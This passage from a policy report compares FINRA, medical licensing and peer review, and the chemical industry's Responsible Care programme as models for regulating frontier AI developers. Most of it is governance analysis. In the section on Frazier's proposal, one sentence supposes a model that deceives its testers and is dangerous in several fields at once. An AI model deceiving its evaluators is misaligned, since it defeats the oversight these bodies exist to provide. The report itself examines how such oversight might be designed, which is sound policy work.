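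The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's power to give government authority to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours that bound their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them. Under these rulings, a private body may help regulate as long as a public official has the final say. FINRA usually meets this test because the SEC approves its rules and can reverse its decisions. An immediate expulsion fails the test because a brokerage that has closed and lost its customers gains little by winning an appeal a year later.

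The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) went further and published an argument that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, because its staff exercise federal power without the appointment the Constitution requires for federal officers. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, argues that such bodies also deprive people of jury trials. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must seek civil penalties for fraud before a jury. FINRA's combination of roles makes it easy to criticize. Washington (2025), in *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication*, places it among a few "specialized" self-regulators that write rules, enforce them and judge the cases.

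No court has accepted the broadest of these arguments against FINRA, and perhaps none ever will. But if Congress created an AI version now, its legal basis would be less secure than the NASD's was when it began.

### Would a copy survive?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks a careful adaptation of FINRA could work for AI but a straight copy would run into trouble. His paper *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) starts with the history of self-regulation in securities. William O. Douglas, the SEC chairman who heard Martin's account of the Whitney vote, described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. The SEC moved to "standing in the room", in Frazier's phrase, when Congress, after repeated failures, gave it more power in 1975 to review and alter the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary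 decisions.

Frazier argues that this creates a dilemma. If the government supervises a private AI regulator loosely, the regulator may exercise public power without enough accountability, and courts may stop it. If the government supervises it closely, approvals and appeals bring back the slowness that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The problem gets worse as the regulator becomes more powerful, since blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars. In the abstract of a longer paper, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts that the case for delegating to private experts is serious, but calls it incomplete because self-regulation has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers.

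Frazier's solution is to divide the work among several private bodies, each specializing in one area of testing under the agency that already handles that subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. They could write standards, run tests and issue provisional certificates. Decisions that force disclosure, impose penalties, suspend a model or shut a company out of the market would stay with a federal agency, or take effect only after prompt agency review.

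This answers the constitutional objection well and takes the power to punish away from people who work for the accused company's competitors. But it weakens detection, because a model that deceives its testers may be dangerous in several fields at once, and each specialist body could reasonably treat it as another's problem. Competing evaluators might also go easy on a developer to win its business. Frazier recognizes the risks of forum shopping and a race toward weaker standards, and proposes a common federal minimum.

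### Thomas's design

Thomas would keep a single body and rely on its structure to control it. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to obey its rules. The supervising agency, not the industry body, would control that threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. The agency could also designate a company that had arranged its affairs to avoid the threshold.

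Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Members would elect the industry governors jointly instead of each appointing its own. These rules could keep a single large company from dominating the board, but they would also give the regulated companies a collective veto over the people meant to watch them. The independent governors would therefore probably be respectable but unlikely to challenge the companies much.

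Enforcement would escalate in steps. Examiners, working separately from the staff who design tests, would audit a model from the selection of its training data to its use after release. They would also check models that a company uses only internally. If a company disputed a finding, the body would first try to agree on a remedy with it. Formal hearings would be rare, and companies could appeal the decisions to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor could suspend models and impose large fines.

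The lighter sanctions may be more useful than they sound. A company that skips a test to save time loses that advantage if the penalty delays it. Four extra weeks of testing could hurt a developer in a close race more than a fine of the size FINRA usually imposes.

The supervisor would also have the power to punish the industry body for neglecting the rules, and to write a rule or bring a case itself if the body did nothing. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, this kind of threat keeps a self-regulator working.

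Two further ideas address problems FINRA has had. Each company would appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the body to sign off on tests. An officer who approved a false report could lose the license and the right to do the same job elsewhere, which would make it harder for a competitor to undo the punishment by hiring the officer, as brokerages do. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, to weaken any one developer's hold over it. This would be less effective than it could be because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models.

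Thomas and the constitutional critics want incompatible things. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board for independence and would let only the board remove its members. If a court decided that the board members were federal officers, they might lose their protection from presidential removal.

### Objections to the model

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but insists it can't be all of it. Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. FINRA's history supports the concern. *Between Contract and Command*, a 2026 law review article, observes that self-policing in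 the early securities industry let larger firms impose costs on smaller ones and keep them out.

An AI body's small membership would make this worse. FINRA has thousands of members, so even a large brokerage is one among many. An AI body might have five or six, and if one refused to cooperate, a large part of the industry would be missing. The *Washington Examiner* article favors the idea on balance, but it also warns of a risk of capture with so few companies and suggests a five-year expiry date. A deadline would force Congress to look at the enforcement record before renewing the body's powers, though members would know when the review was coming and could improve their conduct just for that period.

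The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns of "composition drift", in which the public members of a board acquire conflicts of interest and gradually stop representing the public. It proposes funding safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment. It also questions whether anyone can yet measure the risks well. An examiner could check whether a broker had a customer's money in the right account, but tests of a model carry large uncertainties, and the model may change after the test.

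The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio focused on a different weakness in Hassabis's version. According to Kahn, Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. He also called for independent audits. The three companies' current plan has no route to mandatory rules because the government is not part of it.

### What the companies can't supply themselves

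An earlier proposal in Lawfare for a supervised AI body noted that the Frontier Model Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. A Standards Authority founded by three companies would lack the same things. Much of what makes FINRA's discipline work comes from Congress:

| Feature | FINRA | A body founded by companies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | A company may refuse to join, or leave |
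| Rules | Bind members with the force of law once the SEC approves them | Bind members by contract |
| Evidence | Refusing to answer can end a career | Refusing can cost membership at most |
| Worst sanction | Exclusion from the brokerage business | Loss of membership benefits |
| Oversight | The SEC can reverse decisions and act itself | Whatever the members agree to |
| Antitrust | SEC supervision gives some protection | Ordinary law applies unless the government grants an exemption |

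The companies could copy much of the rest without a statute by writing it into their contracts. They could appoint a board with an independent majority, separate the people who investigate from those who judge, publish guidelines for penalties, and maintain a public record like BrokerCheck. Each of these measures would make a finding against a founder more believable.

Being private also has one legal advantage. The private nondelegation doctrine restricts what Congress may delegate, so it should not stop a purely voluntary association from expelling a member immediately under its own contract. FINRA must now wait for the SEC before an expedited expulsion takes effect, but the expulsion then puts the firm out of business. A private AI body could expel a developer as soon as it reached a verdict, but the developer could keep selling its model.

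Thomas suggests a partial substitute that would not have to wait for Congress. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organize industry for national defense. The agreement would come with protection from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed government-approved standards. A developer that broke the standards would lose its government customers. For some companies, this would be the first sanction large enough to matter, but it would have little effect on a developer that sells mostly to the public.

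## Medical boards and hospital peer review

American doctors, like brokers, need permission to work, but they get it from a state medical board. The board is a public agency, so it is not an industry association in the usual sense, but doctors often hold most of its seats. Eight of the North Carolina Medical Board's 13 members are physicians and three have no clinical background, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Boards license individuals, and a doctor who loses a license cannot practice in that state.

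Hospitals run a private counterpart called peer review. A committee of doctors examines a colleague's work and can recommend limiting or ending the colleague's privileges, meaning permission to treat patients at the hospital. A surgeon needs an operating room, so losing privileges at the only hospital in town can end a local practice even if the surgeon keeps their license.

### From complaint to court

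Most cases begin with a complaint, usually from someone other than a doctor. The Maryland Board of Physicians (2023) received 827 complaints in a year, 482 of them from patients and their families.

A board's staff first check whether it has authority over the matter and whether the conduct would violate the state's medical practice act, the law that defines unprofessional conduct. Many complaints go no further. California's board received 9,707 complaints in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and its complaint unit closed 7,584. The Medical Board of California (2025) lists the main reasons: 1,601 lacked sufficient evidence, 1,586 were outside its jurisdiction, 1,489 involved no violation, and in 1,439 the person who complained did not respond. Some of the complaints in that last group, which made up nearly a fifth of the closures, may have been valid.

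Investigators then collect records and may ask an outside expert to judge the care. At that stage the board can drop the case, order training or an evaluation, or file charges. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners can also send a confidential letter of concern, according to its *Medical Digest* (2024).

A doctor who faces charges has a right to a fair hearing. If the alleged conduct puts patients in immediate danger, the board can suspend the license before it finishes investigating. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards, explains in *About Physician Discipline* that penalties range from a reprimand, a fine or compulsory training to probation, restrictions on practice, suspension and revocation. Some doctors surrender their licenses during an investigation. A doctor who disputes the board's order can ask a court to review it.

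The prospect of a court case can influence the penalty a medical board imposes. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* (McIntosh, Pendo and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Philip Leonard, a Texas neurologist accused of sexual misconduct with at least 17 patients. A jury acquitted him in the one criminal case that went to trial. In 2004 the Texas board restricted his license for ten years and barred him from contact with female patients. A former board president said the board could not afford expert witnesses and wanted to avoid an expensive appeal. The board let Leonard treat women again in 2014. A male patient complained about him in 2015, and he lost his license in 2018.

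The Texas board worried about a single neurologist's legal budget. A frontier AI developer could outspend any association it belonged to, so the association would need a legal fund that members pay into before any of them is accused.

### How often boards punish doctors

*Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by Oshel and Steinbrook for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts actions that clearly limit a doctor's ability to practice, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. The boards took 1,196 such actions in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017. From 2021 to 2023, they averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 licensed physicians. FINRA's bars and suspensions in 2022 came to about 0.9 per 1,000 people it registers, a similar rate.

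Boards also take many milder actions. MDLinx's *4 common reasons doctors get disciplined by state medical boards* cites the Federation's figure of about 8,000 disciplinary actions of all kinds a year, among more than a million doctors.

The rate of serious action varies enormously by state:

| Board | Licensed physicians, 2022 | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
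| Ohio (highest) | 53,110 | 97 | 1.82 |
| New York | 107,789 | 110 | 1.02 |
| California (M.D. board) | 155,684 | 113 | 0.73 |
| Pennsylvania (M.D. board) | 55,824 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Indiana (lowest) | 32,017 | 5 | 0.17 |

Ohio's rate was almost eleven times neighboring Indiana's. Pennsylvania's M.D. board took 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are about equally likely to misbehave in every state, so they blame the boards for the differences. That assumption is reasonable when the gap is this large, but smaller gaps in the ranking mean much less.

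The Federation objects to such rankings. Its spokesman argued in response to an earlier edition that the count ignores reprimands and fines, which often stop a problem early, and that boards work under different laws and budgets (Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading by ignoring full range* (2023)). The ranking also leaves out probation because Oshel and Steinbrook consider most probation conditions unenforceable.

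Comparisons between states depend heavily on which disciplinary actions are counted. A study by John Harris and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist, covered 21,647 actions of every kind from 2010 to 2014 and found that the highest state rate was only about four times the lowest. Delaware had the highest rate in that study but came 51st out of 54 in Public Citizen's ranking for 2021 to 2023. The years differ as well as the measure, so Delaware's board may have changed.

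Boards also base some of their discipline on other boards' actions. The Texas Medical Board (2024) disciplined 22 doctors at one meeting, and seven of the orders related to actions by other states. A board whose doctors often hold licenses elsewhere could therefore look strict without detecting much itself. In Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, Harris says that nobody knows the "right" rate of discipline.

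A better test of state boards is how often they act against doctors whom another body has already judged dangerous. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 physicians whose privileges a hospital or similar organization had restricted for more than 30 days. State boards had taken any action, even a reprimand, against only 51.8 percent of them. The figure was only slightly higher, at 54.1 percent, in the 933 cases where the doctor's peers had found an immediate threat to health or safety.

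Oshel and Steinbrook also found that 75 percent of doctors with five or more malpractice payments had never faced a licensing action. This is weaker evidence because, as the Federation points out, insurers sometimes settle regardless of whether a claim is valid, and patients sue some specialists more than others. Still, insurers' caution is unlikely to explain five payments for one doctor.

Money and staff seem to explain some of the variation. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, found that larger boards, boards with more staff, and boards organizationally independent from state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no apparent difference, but McIntosh and colleagues cite other research that links non-physician members to more severe discipline, so the evidence on outsiders is mixed. States that want strict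 discipline may also be more willing to pay for it, in which case hiring staff for a reluctant board would increase discipline less than these correlations suggest.

### Colleagues who keep quiet

Doctors are often the first to notice that a colleague is drunk at work or no longer competent, and many states legally require them to report it. In 2009, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 2,938 physicians to find out whether they do (*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, 2010). Seventeen percent of respondents had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in the previous three years, and a third of them had not reported the colleague.

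The true share who stayed silent may be higher, because doctors were describing their own conduct and some may have been embarrassed to admit it. Reports to a hospital or clinic also counted, so licensing boards heard about fewer of these colleagues than the two-thirds figure implies.

Of the doctors who stayed silent, 19 percent thought somebody else was dealing with the problem, 15 percent thought a report would achieve nothing, and 12 percent feared retribution (American Medical News, 2010). Eight percent said that it could easily happen to them, the same worry that discourages companies from voting for heavy fines.

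Witnesses who assume that somebody else will speak do not decide independently, so they can all stay silent together. If three witnesses did decide independently, each with a one-third chance of silence, the chance that at least one would report would be 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96 percent. An AI association could reduce the risk that everyone stays silent by making a named person at each company responsible for reporting a skipped test.

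Doctors in practices of one or two people were the least likely to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, at 44 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Reluctant To Report Colleagues For Being Impaired, Incompetent*. They may have had no institution to support them if the colleague retaliated.

The doctors who expected nothing to happen had some reason to. In 2010 an oncology nurse told Michigan's board that Farid Fata was giving patients cancer drugs they didn't need, so that he could bill their insurance. About a year later the board wrote to her that the state had found no wrongdoing. Fata harmed patients for two more years, until his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut down his practice. He was sentenced to 45 years in prison. McIntosh and colleagues cite a study of 280 cases of egregious wrongdoing by doctors, in which at least a fifth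 involved a report that somebody ignored.

### A record that follows the doctor

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986 to make it harder for doctors who lose a license in one state to start again in another. Since September 1990, it has collected reports on licensing actions, malpractice payments and hospital discipline.

A hospital must check the data bank whenever a doctor applies to join its staff, and again at least every two years. State boards may check it too, and for $2.50 per doctor per year they can receive an automatic alert within 24 hours of a new report. The Federation runs a separate service that alerts a board, also within 24 hours, when another state has disciplined a doctor the board licenses. The board can then open its own case, so Texas could discipline those seven doctors without discovering the original misconduct itself.

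No federal law requires boards to consult the data bank. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled in its automatic alerts, and seven of those made no individual searches either. Enrolling all of Indiana's physicians would cost about $80,000 a year, at $2.50 a doctor, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. McIntosh and colleagues report that between 20 and 39 percent of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing, depending on the type of wrongdoing, later returned to practice, sometimes in another state.

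Hospitals must report any professional review action that limits a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that about 75 percent of hospitals reported nothing between September 1990 and the end of 1993. By December 2007, almost half had still never reported a sanction, according to Public Citizen. The share was roughly 45 percent in 2023, according to *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review.

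HealthLeaders found that 70 percent of hospitals in North Dakota had never filed a report, compared with 18 percent in Rhode Island. Some small hospitals may never have had anything to report, which could help explain the gap. The low national total is harder to excuse. Before the data bank opened, the federal government expected hospitals to file 5,000 reports a year and the health care industry expected 10,000, according to Public Citizen. The 17,054 doctors reported over more than 33 years average about 500 a year.

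Hospitals can avoid reporting a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank without openly breaking the law. A suspension of exactly 30 days is too short to require a report. Hospitals must report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation, or in return for the hospital not opening one. Oshel and Steinbrook describe hospitals that evade this rule by arranging for the doctor to resign just before an investigation begins or just after it closes. The hospital avoids a dispute, and the next hospital that checks the data bank finds no report of the resignation.

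Malpractice reports have a similar gap, known as the corporate shield. Some payments go unreported when a claim is settled in the name of a hospital or company instead of the doctor. The same gap could easily arise in AI if a company accepted blame for a false safety report and the executive who signed it took a job at a competitor.

Patients can find out much less about doctors than investors can find out about brokers on BrokerCheck. The public can't look up doctors in the data bank, and the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organization, has long opposed opening it. Patients can find licensing actions on a separate public website, but usually not the hospital discipline that might have warned them earlier.

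### The surgeon in Astoria

Peer review can also fail by punishing the wrong person. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon at the Astoria Clinic, a private group in Astoria, Oregon. Its doctors made up most of the staff at the town's only hospital. They invited him to become a partner, but he declined and opened a competing practice.

Clinic doctors then sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away instead of to Patrick. They refused to cover for him when he was away and criticized him for not having adequate cover. A clinic partner chaired the state board committee that investigated him. The board reprimanded Patrick, then withdrew the reprimand when he went to court.

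In 1981 the hospital's doctors moved to end Patrick's privileges. Another clinic partner chaired the hearing panel, and its members refused to answer questions about their possible bias. Patrick resigned before they decided. He sued the partners under antitrust law. A jury awarded him $650,000, and the trial judge tripled the award, as the law requires.

An appeals court threw out the award under a doctrine that protects private parties from antitrust suits when they carry out a state policy under the state's active supervision. Oregon encouraged peer review and had written rules for it. The court did not defend the review itself, which even medical groups that opposed the verdict acknowledged was grossly unfair, according to LSU Law Center's *State Action Immunity*.

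In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Patrick's victory. Active supervision requires state officials to have, and use, the power to review particular decisions and overturn those that conflict with state policy. Oregon regulated the procedure hospitals followed to remove a doctor, but no state official had that power over the decision itself.

Doctors' organizations had warned that large damages would make reviewers afraid to act against incompetent colleagues (Los Angeles Times' *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages*). The warning was self-interested but plausible, because a volunteer reviewer gained almost nothing by voting to remove a dangerous surgeon and, after Patrick's verdict, could imagine losing a house in a lawsuit.

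### Immunity in return for a fair hearing

Congress had already acted on that worry in November 1986, while Patrick's case was still in the courts. The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* contains a finding that the threat of damages, including triple damages under antitrust law, "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in effective peer review. Under the act, reviewers do not have to pay damages if the action against a doctor meets four conditions, set out in the U.S. Code:

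- The reviewers reasonably believed that it would further quality health care.
- They made a reasonable effort to find out the facts.
- They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair in the circumstances.
- They reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

A court presumes that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. Most of the burden therefore falls on the doctor, and a careful record is valuable to the reviewers.

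The act also describes a hearing that satisfies the third condition. The doctor gets written notice of the proposed action and the reasons for it, and at least 30 days to request a hearing. At the hearing, the doctor can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the other side's. The person or panel in charge must not be in direct economic competition with the doctor. The Astoria hearing would have failed on this requirement alone. In an emergency, a hospital can suspend the doctor first and hold the hearing afterward.

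The protection does not cover civil rights claims or lawsuits by federal and state governments, and a hospital can lose it by failing to report its actions to the data bank. Congress thus let doctors judge their colleagues with less fear of lawsuits, but required their hospitals to share the decisions with other hospitals. The reporting figures show how weak that requirement was in practice.

Disciplined doctors still sue fairly often for defamation, breach of contract and antitrust violations, according to Relias Media's *The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*. The act does not prevent lawsuits, so a reviewer may spend years as a defendant before winning.

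### Dentists and teeth whitening

Being a public agency does not automatically protect a board from antitrust law. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board. The board sent at least 47 official letters ordering non-dentists to stop and warning that they might be committing a crime. The non-dentists left the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of illegally suppressing competition.

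The North Carolina dental board argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was part of the state, but the Supreme Court rejected that defense in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). A board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, not only the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. Having that power is not enough if nobody uses it. The supervisor also can't be an active participant in the same market.

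Law and Hansen found that boards organizationally independent of the state disciplined doctors more often, which suggests that state control may reduce discipline. But a state can review a board's decisions without controlling its staff or investigations, much as the SEC reviews FINRA's decisions. The review protects outsiders from rulings that serve the board members' own businesses, while the independent staff continue to bring cases.

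If a state created an AI safety board and developers' employees held most of the seats, the board would need this kind of supervision to claim the same immunity. A purely private association could not claim that immunity because it has no state supervisor.

### What AI companies could copy

A shared record of sanctions would be the easiest part of medicine's system to copy. An association could list every finding against a member, an auditor or a licensed safety officer, and require members to check the list before hiring or signing a contract. It could also ask government buyers and insurers to check it. Medicine's experience suggests making the check compulsory, recording resignations as well as formal penalties, and having someone outside the companies audit the reports. Naming the responsible individuals would also help, because they can change employers much more easily than a company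 can change its identity.

Immunity in return for fair procedure could matter even more to AI companies than to doctors. If an association wrongly delayed a model and cost its developer $150 million, the gain from an early release in the first section's example, triple damages would be $450 million. A competitor asked to vote for the delay would have good reason to worry about that risk. The 1986 act covers medical review, not AI, and only Congress could grant similar immunity for AI. A good law would withdraw the protection from an association that hides its findings, and the government would enforce that condition more firmly than it has with hospitals.

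An AI industry association would find it harder than a hospital to recruit impartial judges. A hospital can ask a surgeon from another city to hear a case, because that surgeon does not compete with the accused. Frontier developers compete everywhere, so a rule against competitors serving as judges would exclude nearly everyone who works for one. The association would have to choose panel members from universities, government laboratories or retired experts, with strict rules about shares in AI companies.

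An AI association would lack a medical board's power to license, and with only five members, it would struggle to use that power even if it had it. When a state revokes one doctor's license, patients still have thousands of other doctors, but shutting down one of five frontier developers would disrupt millions of customers.

Having few members would also make the association harder for outsiders to monitor. Pennsylvania oversaw nearly 56,000 doctors, so a year without any serious disciplinary actions was an obvious sign that something had gone wrong. If an association with five members punished no one for a year, the members might all have followed the rules, or the association might never have checked. Outsiders would need to see its inspection records to tell which.

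## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Outsiders can measure whether an association's members behave better than other companies more easily in the American chemical industry than in most others, because since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected plants' reports of the toxic chemicals they release. Researchers have used these reports to test Responsible Care, the industry's own safety and environmental program. The main trade association made the program compulsory for its members, but for years it did little to those that neglected it.

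### After Bhopal

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies, and the disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that hardly anyone living more than a few miles from a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company could not restore its reputation by running its own plants well while its competitors ran theirs badly.

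Canadian producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to take part.

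The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and how customers handled the products. They specified practices but not the results a company had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

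### What the association did to a laggard

Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently operated inconsistently with Responsible Care, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002) describes how pressure on slow members increased. At first, only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for carrying out all the practices and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees. Board members and staff then contacted those companies. In June 2000 the board decided to rank the members from 1 to 191 on some parts of their performance and send all of them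 the list.

Nash adds that some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association still said it had expelled no one. The absence of expulsions therefore makes the association look slightly more lenient than it was. But a company that resigned kept its plants and customers and no longer had to follow the codes.

The association was also unlikely to discover that a company had graded itself generously. In the mid-1990s it introduced an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked, for instance, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

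In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

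### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next.

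Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the main comparison but not in a second one that controlled for lasting differences between firms. The second comparison could detect an effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about concluding that the program made its members worse, but they are more confident that it did not improve them.

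The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production.

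### Who belonged

Members also emitted more to begin with than other firms of their size and type, and they tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This pattern suggests adverse selection, in which an arrangement mainly attracts the participants its organisers least want, as health insurance may attract people who expect to be ill.

Suppose, for example, that the Responsible Care label is worth $3 million a year to a dirty firm, which needs it to reassure neighbors and regulators, and $1 million to a clean firm, which can already point to its record. Dues are $500,000. Following the codes would cost the dirty firm another $5 million and the clean firm $200,000. If nobody checks, the dirty firm pays only the dues and gains $2.5 million by joining. If the association enforces the codes, the dirty firm would lose $2.5 million, so it either stays out or cleans up, while the clean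 firm still gains $300,000.

The unenforced label can then drive out the clean firms. Once the public notices that the label means little, its value might fall by 60 percent for everyone. The clean firm would then leave, because the label would be worth $400,000 to it, which is less than the dues. The dirty firm would stay, because the label would still be worth $1.2 million to it.

Responsible Care's membership only partly fits this story. Most of the first members belonged to the association before the label existed, so they hadn't joined for it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 member firms in 1988, and King and Lenox count 130 in 1990. King and Lenox also did not find that dirty firms rushed to join between 1991 and 1996, or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because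 they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. A better description may be that the association started with many heavy polluters and had no means of making them change or leave.

The label could still do harm after a company joined, by giving it less reason to spend money on being careful. King and Lenox compare the label to insurance, because a member that had an accident could point to the codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

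### A second look at pollution

Members and non-members differed from the start, so simply comparing their progress can mislead. A dirty plant may have many cheap improvements left to make, or it may be dirty because improvements are expensive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow will find it cheaper to meet the program's goals and more attractive to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana participates for a reason unrelated to conditions there. The method works only if Dow's work in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

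In a working version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, which covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in Responsible Care made no reliable difference to pollution on average. The plausible effects ranged from a 2 percent fall in pollution per employee to a 12 percent rise. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program, which would cancel about four years of the average plant's progress. The estimate changed so much between versions that the exact figure deserves little weight. But neither version found that joining led companies to pollute less on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

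Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also report raw figures that the association could have advertised. Members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 percent for non-members. The advantage disappeared when they compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members. An AI association could publish equally impressive figures about its members' progress, and few readers would have the data to correct them.

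### The case for shared reputation

The program's defenders can argue that emissions are the wrong test. Companies with a shared reputation have a reason to police one another, and an accident had ruined the chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox's results on membership support the point about shared reputation. Large firms, firms that mainly made chemicals, and firms with well-known names were more likely to belong, and they had the most to lose from another company's accident.

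Chief executives also met every quarter in regional groups, where those from leading firms pressed the others to follow the codes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* argues that these meetings, the signed annual reports and the compulsory safety self-audits drew senior managers' attention to safety.

A study of 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that Responsible Care reduced the chance of a serious accident at members' plants by 69 percent. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. The estimated chance of such an accident at a member's plant in any year was 1.32 percent, compared with 4.31 percent if the same plant had been outside the programme.

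This is the best evidence in the programme's favour, but it depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. Membership looks beneficial only if members' plants would otherwise have been almost four times as dangerous as non-members' plants. Some difference is believable, because members had larger plants in more polluting branches of the industry. But the result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated benefit shrank from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.66.

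Li and colleagues (2014) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the program may have worked only in its early years, when Bhopal was a recent memory, or that the rest of the industry may have caught up.

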